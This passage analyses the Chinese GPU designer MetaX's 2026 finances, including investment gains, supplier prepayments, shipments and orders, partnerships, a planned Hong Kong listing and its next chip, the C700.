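Revenue rose 44.7% in the first half of 2026, but the profit of 612 million yuan came from investments. MetaX recorded 926 million yuan in gains on financial assets, nearly all from increases in their market value, and told shareholders that such gains would not last. A subsidiary that MetaX set up during those six months reported almost the same amount in operating profit, and presumably holds the investments. MetaX later described them as stakes in companies along its supply chain.

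The third quarter reversed this pattern. The financial assets lost 383 million yuan between July and September, while the main business earned 308 million, according to calculations in 凤凰网's *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). MetaX made a profit excluding one-off items for the second quarter in a row, according to 第一财经's *沐曦股份：前三季度营收28.24亿元，同比增长128.45%* (2026). Revenue was 367% higher than a year earlier, although the third quarter of 2025 had been weak. MetaX also sold more in these three months than in the previous six, which is a better sign of progress.

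Much of the money has gone to suppliers before their goods arrive. These prepayments rose from 834 million yuan at the start of 2026 to 2.2 billion in June and 2.31 billion in September. MetaX attributes them to growing demand, long purchasing cycles and the international situation, and warns that the materials might arrive late or never. It doesn't name the recipients. The C600 is a plausible reason, because a chip designer that needs Chinese foundry capacity and memory, both scarce, would have to pay early for them. Customers owed MetaX 1.42 billion yuan in September, equal to half its revenue for the year so far.

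### Shipments, orders and customers

By the end of 2025 MetaX had sold more than 55,000 GPUs of all kinds. Sources disagree on when sales reached 25,000. 环球网 gives the end of March 2025, while 李 gives the end of June. March fits the revenue better, because it implies that MetaX took in about 44,000 yuan for each GPU sold over the rest of the year. June would imply only about 24,000 yuan, well below the 2024 average price of a C-series board, which was above 31,000 yuan.

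MetaX has not said how many C600s it has sold. It attributes its growth in 2026 to higher GPU shipments but does not break them down by model. The third-quarter jump came soon after the C600 entered mass production, but older chips could account for much of it. MetaX had 1.43 billion yuan of inventory in June, about two and a half times the cost of everything it had sold in the previous six months.

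Evidence of demand for the C600 is also thin. 李 reports that internet companies, financial institutions and server makers had expressed interest in testing it, which doesn't mean they will buy it. 环球网 puts MetaX's total orders at 1.43 billion yuan on 5 September 2025, again without naming the chips. MetaX's revenue over the three quarters from October 2025 was 1.73 billion yuan, so it could have delivered all of those orders by mid-2026. Advance payments from customers fell from 116 million yuan to 35 million in the first half of 2026, which doesn't suggest that many customers were hurrying to reserve C600s, though Chinese buyers often pay late.

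MetaX's partners include the Shanghai branch of the telecoms operator China Unicom, which signed a cooperation agreement with the company on computing clusters. MetaX is also building a large cluster in Wuxi with 云工场科技 and has formed a joint venture with the robot maker UBTECH to develop chips for robots. In July 2026 a satellite carrying a MetaX GPU reached orbit to test how well the chip works in space. MetaX gives no purchase amounts for any of these projects, so they are better evidence of companies' willingness to work with MetaX than of sales.

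The largest clusters MetaX describes as in commercial use still have about a thousand cards, though in early 2026 it was working towards ten thousand. MetaX claims in its interim report that its thousand-card training run reached 60 to 80% utilisation, but the report doesn't explain the calculation.

### The Hong Kong listing and the C700

MetaX also wants to sell shares in Hong Kong. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *China's Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale* that the money would pay for new GPUs, supply chain investments and expansion abroad. In July, Chan (2026) cited unnamed sources in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* who said that MetaX had filed confidentially and hoped to list by the end of the year. Shareholders have approved the plan for 24 months, but according to its interim report, MetaX still needed permission from regulators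 in mainland China and Hong Kong.

MetaX's share price peaked at 1,033 yuan in July 2026 and fell to 450 by the close on 30 October, still more than four times the issue price, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026). A new share plan for 876 employees sets a revenue target of 6 billion yuan for 2027. MetaX would meet the target if its revenue in each quarter of 2027 matched that of the third quarter of 2026.

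MetaX began developing the C700, the next chip in the series, in April 2025 and was still developing it in June 2026. The company has set aside 1.62 billion yuan from its Shanghai listing for the chip, almost twice the amount for the C600. MetaX says the C700 will have more computing speed, memory and bandwidth than the C600 but has published no figures.
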